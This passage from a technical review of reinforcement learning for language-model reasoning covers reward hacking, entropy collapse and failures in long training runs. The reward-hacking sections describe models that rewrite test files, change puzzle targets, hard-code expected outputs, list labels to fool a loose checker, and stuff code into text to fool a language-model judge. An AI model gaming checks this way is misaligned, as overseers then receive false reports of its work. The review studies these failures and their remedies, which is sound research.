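With GRPO, partial credit has the same problem as a small format bonus. If the rest of the group passes no tests, a program that passes a fifth of them by printing a constant is reinforced as strongly as a full solution would be. The all-or-nothing rule prevents this, but it leaves more groups with no successes and therefore no update.

Weak tests don't always do visible harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short programming tasks whose original tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that stricter tests reject. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.20. Undeserved rewards did not become more common over 800 steps. A program that accidentally fails on an unusual input can earn an undeserved reward, but that accident is hard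 to repeat on the next problem, whereas printing memorised answers works on every problem with guessable tests.

Zhang also found that checking 16 sampled programs per task predicted which test suites would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

### Hacking inherited from earlier training data

Some coding agents can also edit the files that test their work. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment to study this. The model gets a Countdown arithmetic puzzle as two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test. It can write a correct expression, or it can cheat by changing the numbers in the puzzle or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Training rewards the model for passing the test and for following a basic format. A separate program, hidden from training, checks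 whether the model solved the original puzzle. The difference between the test pass rate and the rate of correct solutions is the exact hacking rate.

With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, found the loophole and learned to exploit it. The other six kept solving puzzles honestly and improved at it.

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. Both the distillation and the filter are common practice. But when o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it had occasionally cheated by rewriting the test so that it always passed, which the filter couldn't detect. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples, or roughly 190, showed hacking.

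After the fine-tuning alone, hacking rates were close to zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90%, and their real success collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Gupta and Joshi count two of the six fine-tuned models as hacking and the other four as hacking little or not at all.

Whether the smaller models learned to hack depended partly on the share of hacked examples in the fine-tuning data. When Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacked solutions, all three 3B models they tested learned to hack. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with each set. The 5% set had only 100 hacked examples, fewer than the original data, so the model probably resisted hacking earlier because the share of hacked examples was low, not because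 there were too few of them.

The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the hacked examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found the loophole through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems, where the models hard-coded outputs. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and showed them up to three tests per problem. GPT-5-nano then judged whether each program that passed those tests was cheating, for example by copying their expected values. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones. The cheating rate rose from 4% before training to 41% at the end for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

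Removing the hacked solutions before fine-tuning worked best. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly hacked and solved about 78% of puzzles, more than under any other remedy. This filtering requires checking every solution against the original puzzle, but only once. Prompt instructions not to modify the tests quickly suppressed hacking, but they also reduced honest performance, which fell to zero with the stricter wording.

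Penalizing hacks during training worked better than those instructions. The penalty reduced the reward for a hacked solution from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and larger reductions worked better. Every hack in this environment changes a file, so comparing the files before and after was enough to detect one.

Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of responses, such a partial penalty should discourage hacking only on problems that the model can sometimes solve honestly. If four responses solve the puzzle and four hack it for a reward of 0.25, the hacks get an advantage of −1. If one response hacks it and the other seven fail, the hack gets the maximum advantage despite the penalty. Setting the reward for a detected hack to zero would keep GRPO from reinforcing it in the second case too.

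### Stricter checking of logic rules

A policy can also exploit a checker it cannot edit if the checker tests too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logic rule that explains the labels. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The loose checker tests only whether the model's output labels every train correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name without explaining the labels.

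The strict checker renames all the trains and cars, then applies the model's output to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names no longer matches anything. The difference between the two checkers' results therefore shows how often a model used the shortcut.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the loose checker, the loose and strict scores diverged at around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is strong evidence that the loose reward caused the shortcut, though it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

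Helff and colleagues also tested 16 existing model configurations on 1,000 puzzles. Five of the eight configurations that they classify as trained with RLVR used the shortcut, and none of the eight that they classify as trained without it did. GPT-5-nano used it 368 times, GPT-5-mini 83 times at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest, and GPT-5 four times. They describe the shortcut as specific to models trained with RLVR. This comparison is weaker evidence than their training experiment because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained its models, so the classification is partly presumed.

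### The fooled judge in Gaia2

Strict rules can't cover tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing an email. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution, requiring exact matches for items such as an email's identifier and using a language model to judge free text.

When the team at Meta used this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent began to put increasingly complicated code into text fields, which caused the language model judge to accept wrong answers. This happened in search tasks, where the agent's only action that counts is the message giving its answer, so the judge's verdict on that message decided almost the whole reward.

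The team added a task-independent check on the style of the text and saw no further reward hacking in follow-up runs. The team's description doesn't say how often the exploit occurred or at which training step it started. The combined verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts and had a precision of 99%, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. These figures measure accuracy on a fixed set of attempts, which is a poor guide to how a verifier behaves in training, as the fine-tuned checker of Huang and colleagues showed.

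### Accidental and deliberate loopholes

Some of these cases are better evidence about ordinary training recipes than others. Some loopholes surprised the teams that found them, but in other cases researchers had built or chosen a checker that they knew the policy could exploit.

| Case | Origin of the loophole | What the policy exploited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's helpfulness reward | Accidental, in R1's own training | Learned reward model |
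| DeepCoder | Accidental, in a real recipe | Problems with few unit tests |
| Zhao and colleagues | Accidental, in a training run | Language model as judge |
| Froger and colleagues | Accidental, in the team's own runs | Language model judging free text |
| Huang and colleagues | Accidental, in a comparison of checkers | Fine-tuned language model |
| *AdvJudge-Zero* | Existing weakness, in a study of attacks on judges | Language model as judge |
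| Helff and colleagues | Deliberate use of a loose checker | Program that tested only the labels |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Deliberate, in a purpose-built environment | Test files the model could edit |
| Egashira and colleagues | Deliberate, with planted errors | Program that accepted a trigger |

The policy exploited a neural network in four of the five accidental cases and a shortage of tests in the fifth, DeepCoder. No policy in these cases fooled a program that compares mathematical answers, which supports the open projects' original choice of such programs for mathematics.

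That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because most projects measured the training reward with the same verifier that supplied it, so any exploits would have been scored as successes. Khalifa and colleagues note that reward hacking in ordinary mathematics training remains unstudied. Huang and colleagues checked for it directly in their rule-only run, where the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout. Their method needs only 1,000 extra responses and a second judge at each checkpoint, so other projects could feasibly repeat it.

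## Why did entropy collapse, and which remedies held?

A policy can stop learning even when its verifier makes no mistakes. GRPO trains a policy by comparing different responses to the same question, but training tends to make those responses more alike. Teams measure the policy's entropy to track how much variety is left.

### What policy entropy measures

At each position in a response, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability π(*a*). The entropy of that distribution is

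$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

If four possible next tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17, and if the model is certain of one token, the entropy is zero. Policy entropy is the average over all positions in the sampled responses. It is usually low, because the preceding text leaves a real choice at only a few positions.

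*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked this average in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In every model, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient updates. By update 800, a third of the way through the run, the figures were 94% and 93%.

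### Why a collapsed policy stops learning

Suppose the policy has two approaches to a question, only one of which leads to the right answer. If it takes each approach half the time, all eight responses agree in less than 1% of groups. If it takes one approach 95% of the time, they agree in 66% of groups, and at 99% they agree in 92%. When all eight agree, the question produces no update. If the dominant approach is the wrong one, the policy rarely samples the response that could correct it.

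Entropy collapse is a different failure from reward exploitation. In the runs of Cui and colleagues, the policies earned their rewards with right answers, and accuracy rose as entropy fell. But collapse can make an existing shortcut permanent. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a policy stuck producing the correct format with wrong results.

Repairing the verifier after a collapse may not help. If a policy always gives the same empty answer and the old verifier accepted it, all eight responses earned 1 before the repair and earn 0 after it, so the advantages are still zero. The repair can have an effect only once the policy produces at least one different response.

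### Why ordinary training lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the change in entropy after one update. In its simplest form, for an idealised version of the policy gradient, it is

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *A*(*a*) is the advantage of choosing token *a*. The covariance is positive when likely tokens have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls.

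A position might have two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token leads to better answers, the advantages might be +0.1 and −0.9, whose probability-weighted average is zero. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then +0.20, and entropy falls. If the rare token is better, with advantages of −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises.

Likelier answers usually earn more reward, because a model that can solve a question usually solves it by its likelier route. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without clipping, and found that the covariance between likelihood and reward closely tracked the fall in entropy. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on questions the model found easy.

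*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) found that responses with positive advantages consistently had higher likelihoods than those with negative ones, which explains why their effects on entropy don't cancel even though GRPO's advantages average to zero within a group. The paper also found that training only on positive advantages lowers entropy at most steps, while training only on negative ones raises it. Keeping wrong answers in training should therefore slow the collapse and preserve the accuracy gains that Mu and colleagues found.

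The formula's derivation treats each token's score at each position as a separate adjustable number, but a real network shares its parameters across all of them. The derivation also leaves out clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the formula's predictions contradicted the paper's experiments, in which clipping clearly affected entropy.

### A proposed law linking entropy and accuracy

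Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to entropy and validation accuracy *R* over the course of each run:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data, but three algorithms gave the same curve. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*. If *a* were 20 points and *b* were 70, for example, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero, so a run whose entropy had fallen to 0.1 would have little accuracy left to gain.

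The curve predicts well within its own setting. From only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 runs, the team predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. A project could use this kind of fit to stop an unpromising run early.

This law doesn't show that low entropy makes a model worse, since taken literally it gives the highest accuracy at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues argue instead that a run that keeps its entropy can depart from the curve and exceed its accuracy ceiling. They fitted the curve only to runs without entropy control, and they acknowledge that projects with other starting models or off-policy training data saw different patterns. Two quantities that both change smoothly during training will also fit a smooth curve whether or not one causes the other, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* leaves the causal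 question open.

Later comparisons weaken the link between entropy and accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) trained 3B and 7B models with several methods. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its final models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH-500 problems. Preserving more entropy did not reliably raise accuracy, and the ranking of methods changed with model size and benchmark. When each 7B model gave its single most likely answer, DAPO had the best MATH-500 score, 77.2%. With 64 attempts per problem, two other methods solved 94.8% and 94.0% of problems at least once, compared with DAPO's 92.6%.

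Low entropy may still have a downside that accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also more miscalibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

### Clip-higher

*DAPO* reports that GRPO's clip limits probability increases much more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones. With the usual clip of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one rollout step. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so the clip doesn't restrain it. The policy can therefore quickly raise the probability of tokens that are already likely, but can only slowly raise that of rare ones. In the paper's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

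Clip-higher raises only the upper limit. DAPO set it to 0.28, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning run, which *Scaling Up RL* describes, set it to 0.4. The last column shows how many rollout steps a token would need to go from 0.01 to 0.5 if it rose to the limit every time:

| Upper clip | Limit for a token at 0.01 | Limit for a token at 0.9 | Steps from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.012 | None in practice | 22 |
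| 0.28 (DAPO) | 0.0128 | None in practice | 16 |
| 0.4 (NVIDIA) | 0.014 | None in practice | 12 |

In practice, a token's probability rises more slowly, because the policy must first sample the rare token in a correct response. The clip of 10 in *DeepSeek-R1* would let the same token's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one step, so a replication that kept the default clip may have had a collapse problem that DeepSeek's run did not.

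DAPO kept the lower limit at 0.2, on the grounds that a looser one would push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero and narrow the range of responses the policy samples. NVIDIA tried tightening it to 0.1, which raised entropy because the policy moved away from penalized tokens more slowly, but 0.2 gave better scores. Raising the upper limit to 0.4 gave the best validation results of the settings NVIDIA tried.

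Clip-higher added two points to DAPO's AIME 2024 score, and the DAPO team says it solved the entropy collapse in their runs. When Cui and colleagues tested it, entropy and accuracy rose early in training, but then the run became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and declined. Clip-higher raised their 32B model's AIME 2024 score from 21.8% to 35.6% but lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.2% to 77.2%.

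### Dynamic sampling

Dynamic sampling filters out questions that produce no update. The trainer discards any question whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If 44% of groups gave no update, as Bay and Yearick calculated for groups of eight responses, the trainer would need to sample about 914 questions to fill a batch of 512.

The DAPO team added dynamic sampling because the share of questions the model answered correctly in every sample kept growing during training. The nominal batch size stayed the same, but fewer questions contributed to each update, which made the updates noisier. The extra sampling did not noticeably lengthen the run, since the longest responses take up most of the sampling time and the model converged in fewer steps. NVIDIA also saw faster improvement with dynamic sampling than without it.

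Dynamic sampling restores the learning signal but doesn't stop entropy from falling. Cui and colleagues filtered out questions whose sampled responses were all right or all wrong in every run, and entropy still collapsed in all 11 models. Dynamic sampling also drops questions on which the policy has settled on one wrong approach. Those questions wouldn't have produced an update anyway, but the policy can learn from them again only if its responses become varied again.

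### Higher temperature

Raising the sampling temperature also makes responses more varied. At temperature *T*, the chance of sampling a token is proportional to π(*a*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>, where π(*a*) is its original probability. If two tokens have original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model samples the second 14% of the time at a temperature of 1.2 and 2.5% of the time at 0.6.

Early in training, NVIDIA compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. At 0.6, training became unstable, and both the average reward and the AIME 2024 score dropped sharply. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the 0.6 run. The team thought a stronger model might do better with less randomness, so it repeated the test late in training, but the higher temperature again gave steadier progress.

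Even so, entropy kept falling at the higher temperature, and NVIDIA concluded that raising the temperature only delays collapse. Temperature changes which responses are sampled for training, but the update still favours correct answers with high probability over those with low probability. NVIDIA also warned that the best temperature may depend on the model.

### Entropy bonuses

A more direct remedy is to add to the training objective an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for staying random. Classical reinforcement learning often uses one. Cui and colleagues tried four bonus sizes with a language model. Bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly changed entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A bonus of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with other methods.

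The size of the vocabulary may explain why an entropy bonus is so hard to use. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 and one sensible alternative 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If it instead spreads the 0.1 evenly over 1,000 meaningless tokens, the entropy is 1.02 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large. When a policy drifts into noise for this reason, the failure is a loss artefact rather than a reward exploit, because it comes from the bonus and not from a flaw in the verifier.

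An adaptive bonus sets a target entropy and applies the bonus only when it is needed to keep the policy's entropy near the target. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* partly credits the project's results to this method and high-temperature sampling, and concludes that preventing early collapse is critical for the best test performance. NVIDIA tested clip-higher, a small KL penalty and an adaptive bonus inspired by Skywork's against plain GRPO, whose entropy dropped sharply and stayed low. All three reduced the collapse to varying degrees. NVIDIA judged the adaptive bonus the most flexible, but chose the other two because the bonus adds another sensitive setting to tune, the target entropy.

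### The dispute over the KL penalty

The reference policy usually has higher entropy than the policy in training, so the KL penalty should slow the collapse, but it also slows learning. Projects that looked at the same question came to different decisions:

| Project | Starting model | KL penalty | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Base | None | Long reasoning requires moving far from the start |
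| Dr. GRPO | Base | None | A rule-based verifier stays accurate wherever the policy goes |
| Cui and colleagues | Base | Tested, then dropped | Entropy held steady but accuracy got worse |
| NVIDIA | Distilled | 0.0001 | Steadier training and higher entropy |
| Skywork-OR1 | Distilled | None | Ablations supported leaving it out |

NVIDIA argued that the case for dropping the KL penalty applies mainly to base models. Its own model could already write coherent reasoning, so it had less need to move far from the reference policy, and the penalty also limited overfitting to misleading rewards. NVIDIA set the coefficient to a tenth of the one for R1-Zero and 1/400 of the one in the original GRPO work. Even so, the penalty could eventually dominate the loss, so the team periodically replaced the reference policy.

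The formula for the penalty supports part of NVIDIA's argument. If training raises a token's probability from 0.9 under the reference policy to 1, the penalty at that position is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If it raises the probability from 0.01 to 1, the penalty is 4.6, about 44 times as large. The penalty therefore restricts a model that must learn new behaviour much more than one that is refining existing behaviour. It is also a weak defence against collapse, because it stays small when an already likely token becomes more likely.

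Skywork-OR1 is the main challenge to NVIDIA's position, because it also started from distilled models and did better without the penalty. The two projects differ in model size, tasks and clipping, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the type of starting model can't be the whole explanation. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) considers NVIDIA's reasons but still omits the penalty, arguing that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful. Training both a base model and its distilled version with and without the penalty would settle much of the disagreement, but none of these projects reports that comparison.

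### Covariance-based clipping

Cui and colleagues' own remedy restricts the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. For each token *y* in a batch, the trainer calculates

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y)=\big(\ln\pi(y)-\overline{\ln\pi}\big)\big(A(y)-\overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65 on this measure, while the average over all tokens was 0.003.

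The first method, Clip-Cov, removes a random selection of the tokens that score between 1 and 5 from the update, which is only 0.02% of the batch, or about 400 of two million tokens. The second, KL-Cov, keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty to them. Unlike the disputed penalty, this one compares the policy with the copy frozen at the start of the same rollout step, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move.

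Clip-Cov probably works mostly by protecting rare tokens in wrong answers from a strong push towards zero. Verma gives the usual explanation for such methods, that they hold back tokens the model is already too confident about, but Clip-Cov's formula gives high scores to a different group. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero, and an advantage in a group of eight can't exceed 2.65. For a very likely token to score 5.65, the typical token in the batch would need a probability of about 0.12, and models writing mathematics are far more certain than that. But a token with a probability of 0.005 in a wrong answer can score about 5. NVIDIA's finding that a tighter lower clip raises entropy is consistent with the rare-token explanation.

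Cui and colleagues trained on DAPO's mathematics questions and tested on seven benchmarks. Each average below is the unweighted mean of the seven published scores. The averages in their own table differ by up to 1.3 points and put KL-Cov slightly ahead of Clip-Cov at 7B.

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B on AIME 2024 | 32B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% | 21.8% | 84.2% |
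| Clip-higher | 39.8% | 46.5% | 35.6% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% | 32.3% | 87.0% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% | 36.8% | 84.6% |

The gain over GRPO is two to three points at 7B and five to six at 32B. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to explore once its entropy stopped falling. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off near its minimum, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov also gave the steadier entropy curve of the two methods. Both methods take a few lines of code to add, and verl's *Recipe* (2025) includes scripts for KL-Cov at both sizes.

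### When entropy rises too far

Too much entropy also causes problems. The DAPO team associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, but found that a slow rise in entropy helped performance. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) warns that entropy can swing between collapse and explosion, permanently damaging the run's performance. In its experiments with entropy controlled at different levels, performance was best at an intermediate level.

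Remedies for entropy collapse can push entropy too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that clip-higher prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later. Early responses in that run contained varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but between steps 80 and 200 the responses settled into templates built on words such as "so" and "let". The researchers interpret this shift as a sign of entropy explosion, though more uniform wording would ordinarily suggest lower entropy.

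Verma's book follows one small project through both faults. He trained a 4B model to answer questions by searching for documents, and changed the method after each failure:

| Version | Remedy | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled |
| 2 and 3 | Fixed entropy bonus | Collapsed with a small bonus, exploded into incoherent text with a large one |
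| 4 | Clip-higher | Collapsed later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov, with clip-higher kept at 0.28 | Swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts, then declined slowly |

Verma concludes that a fixed entropy bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. That is too strong as a general rule, since Cui and colleagues found a size that held entropy steady, though both found that the workable range was narrow.

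Version 5 is encouraging but weak evidence for Clip-Cov. Verma first recorded that entropy had settled at 0.73, then corrected this when it kept drifting down towards 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy rose during that slow decline, by 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another, so falling entropy isn't always a bad sign. The published curves are interpolated between a few logged values. Version 5 scored best in its family on a 500-question test, but two evaluations of it gave 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. He also lists runs in which Clip-Cov made abrupt corrections or failed to stop response length from collapsing.

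*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a much worse failure, in which its 7B run with Clip-Cov went from solving 60.8% of MATH-500 problems at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Over the same interval, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. When every response in a group fails, the advantages and covariance scores are all zero, so Clip-Cov has no tokens to act on. The researchers describe this as a self-sustaining state of near-total failure. KL-Cov did not fail in this way and had the best average of the 7B runs, at 35.7%. Verma judged his run's entropy to be under control after only 750 steps, far too few to reveal a failure like this one.

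## What went wrong only when runs were prolonged?

Some faults appeared only after training had looked healthy for a long time. *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, gives the fullest account, describing about 16,000 GPU-hours of training on one 1.5B model. The team split the training into eight consecutive runs and changed the settings whenever something broke or progress stalled. Long runs at other projects failed for other reasons, including the choice of questions and, in one type of model, tiny numerical differences between the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them.

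### NVIDIA's eight runs

The team's main fix was a hard reset, which replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and clears the optimiser's state. To decide when to intervene, the team monitored scores on AIME 2024, Codeforces, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (instruction following) and a graph-colouring puzzle. It also tracked response length, entropy and the KL divergence between the policy and its reference.

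| Run | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and a limit of about 8,000 tokens | Responses shortened, then lengthened as scores rose; scores became unstable and fell near the end |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again while length stayed fairly stable |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Length suddenly jumped, because the model repeated its answers and didn't stop |
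| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Responses became modestly shorter; scores began to plateau |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per question instead of 16, with two hard resets | Length and scores rose together |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, back to 16 responses per question | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones in other areas |

The team monitored training with questions drawn from the benchmarks it used for its final results. It relied on those questions to decide when to reset or change the recipe, so the published gains may be slightly too high.

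When the team extended run 1 without changing anything, the Codeforces score dropped sharply. In other cases, scores stalled while the KL divergence spiked. The team responded to both problems with a hard reset.

An exploit of the code reward is unlikely to explain the Codeforces drop, because run 2 used the same reward and its scores kept improving. The reward could in principle have caused such a drop, since it gave a program credit for the fraction of tests it passed, while NVIDIA's final evaluation counted only full passes. DeepCoder's developers avoided this kind of partial credit.

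### How the KL penalty takes over

At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the KL penalty is zero and has no effect on the update. The penalty then grows as the policy learns and moves away. Leaving aside how GRPO rescales rewards, the trainer is roughly maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}D_t$$

where *D<sub>t</sub>* is the divergence from the reference policy at token *t*. Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens and the average divergence is 0.1 per token. The sum is 500, so with R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 the penalty is 0.5. That is as much as the model could gain by raising its success rate on a question from 50% to 100%. With NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty is 0.05.

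Meanwhile, the possible gain in reward shrinks. A question that the model already solves 95% of the time can add only another 0.05 to the average reward. Eventually the penalty for moving further matches the remaining gain, and the updates stop making progress.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes an experiment in which the Skywork team trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with a longer limit of 16K tokens, once with the penalty and once without it. With the penalty, the policy moved rapidly back towards the original model, and the AIME 2024 score did not improve much. The longer limit may have contributed, because a longer response accumulates a larger total penalty.

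A hard reset deals with the same problem without removing the penalty. It replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, which returns the divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer opposes what the model has already learned. It also clears the optimiser's state. NVIDIA used AdamW, which sets the direction and size of each step from running averages of past gradients and their squares. Clearing those averages stops earlier gradients from influencing later updates. NVIDIA always replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimiser's state together, so its results don't show which one helped.

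It is also unclear whether the team returned the policy itself to a checkpoint from before the Codeforces drop. If it did, that alone could explain much of the recovery.

The KL spikes are harder to explain by a penalty that has grown too strong, because that would hold the policy in place and keep the divergence steady or falling. A spike means the policy moved far despite the penalty. Resetting the reference policy brings the measured divergence to zero whatever the state of the policy, so the drop isn't a sign of recovery. Resetting too late could even make a damaged policy the new reference.

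DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference policy every 400 steps, NVIDIA reset its reference policy when scores fell or stalled, and Skywork dropped the KL penalty. None of them compared these three approaches in long runs that were otherwise the same.

### Did long training cause the failure in run 3?

NVIDIA's model stopped ending its responses properly just after the team added instruction-following data. No control run separates the effect of the new task mix from that of longer training, so it's unclear whether prolonging the run caused the failure.

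The new data is the more obvious possible cause. Response length had stayed fairly stable through run 2, which used the original four kinds of task. The added synthetic prompts paired a task with a random instruction, such as writing an essay in three paragraphs, and a program checked whether the response followed the instruction. NVIDIA modelled these prompts on IFEval, which also includes instructions that set a minimum number of words. If the added prompts included any of those, repeating text would have been an easy way to earn the reward.

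But the jump came suddenly after run 3 had been going for some time, so a slow change that built up over many updates could also explain it. Every update on a finished wrong answer makes the end-of-response token a little less likely, as described earlier. This decline might have no visible effect for thousands of updates, then abruptly lengthen responses once the token became too unlikely.

The mathematics reward may have let the habit persist. NVIDIA's checkers looked for a final answer in a LaTeX box. If they accepted answers from unfinished responses, a model could have solved the problem, repeated its answer until the token limit, and still earned full reward. The need for a separate penalty on such responses suggests that the existing rewards did not discourage them enough.

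Two extra runs would have distinguished between the explanations. One would have continued from run 2 on the original tasks for as long as run 3 lasted, and the other would have included the instruction-following data from the start. The share of runaway responses that came from each type of task would also be a clue, and easier to get, but *Scaling Up RL* doesn't report it. The penalty's success doesn't show which explanation is right, since a penalty would discourage runaway responses whatever caused them.

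### The plateau and the last three runs

Sampling more responses per question helps most with questions the model rarely solves. If the success rate is 2%, a group of 16 contains at least one right answer 28% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 48% of the time. On tasks with a right-or-wrong reward, doubling the group lets the model learn from many more of its hardest questions. This could explain why scores started rising again in runs 6 and 7, but so could the two hard resets in the same runs.

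Run 8 also raised the token limit and reduced the group size. The model adapted quickly to the higher limit, although it had spent most of its training under the lower one.

Skywork's controlled test gives better evidence that raising the limit late is harmless. The team trained one copy of the distilled 7B model with a 16K limit throughout and another with an 8K limit until step 540 and 16K afterwards. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. Its response length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit went up.

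### Skywork's long runs

Skywork also tested whether the data could make a run fail. It trained an early version of its 32B model on DeepScaleR's collection of competition problems and, separately, on its own mixture, with the same settings and about the same number of steps. On DeepScaleR's collection, the AIME 2024 score improved slightly at first, but after 300 steps it fell sharply and eventually returned to its starting level.

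The questions therefore had a large effect on whether the model could keep improving. DeepScaleR's collection had worked well for smaller models but may have suited a 32B model less well. Skywork's mixture drew on more varied sources and included harder problems. Wrong answer keys are a less likely cause, because adding questions with possibly wrong keys to Skywork's mixture made little difference over the first 900 steps.

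The number of gradient updates per rollout step also matters more in long runs. Updates after the first use responses that a slightly older policy generated. Skywork compared one, two and four updates per step on the 7B model. With two or four, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps, and test scores later stopped improving consistently. Scores rose more slowly with one update but finished higher, reaching 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025 after 2,700 steps.

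Splitting the same samples into more updates leaves fewer samples for each, so the team checked whether the smaller batches were responsible. Runs that made one update per step with equally small batches still did better in the end, which makes the reuse of older samples the more likely cause. Anyone who compared these settings only early in training would have chosen the wrong one.

NVIDIA made four updates per step, within the range where entropy collapsed in Skywork's runs. That may be one reason NVIDIA needed several remedies for it.

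### Thousands of steps on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, took prolonged training to an extreme by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They sampled 1,024 answers at every step. The stored answer was 12.8, although the exact value rounds to 12.7.

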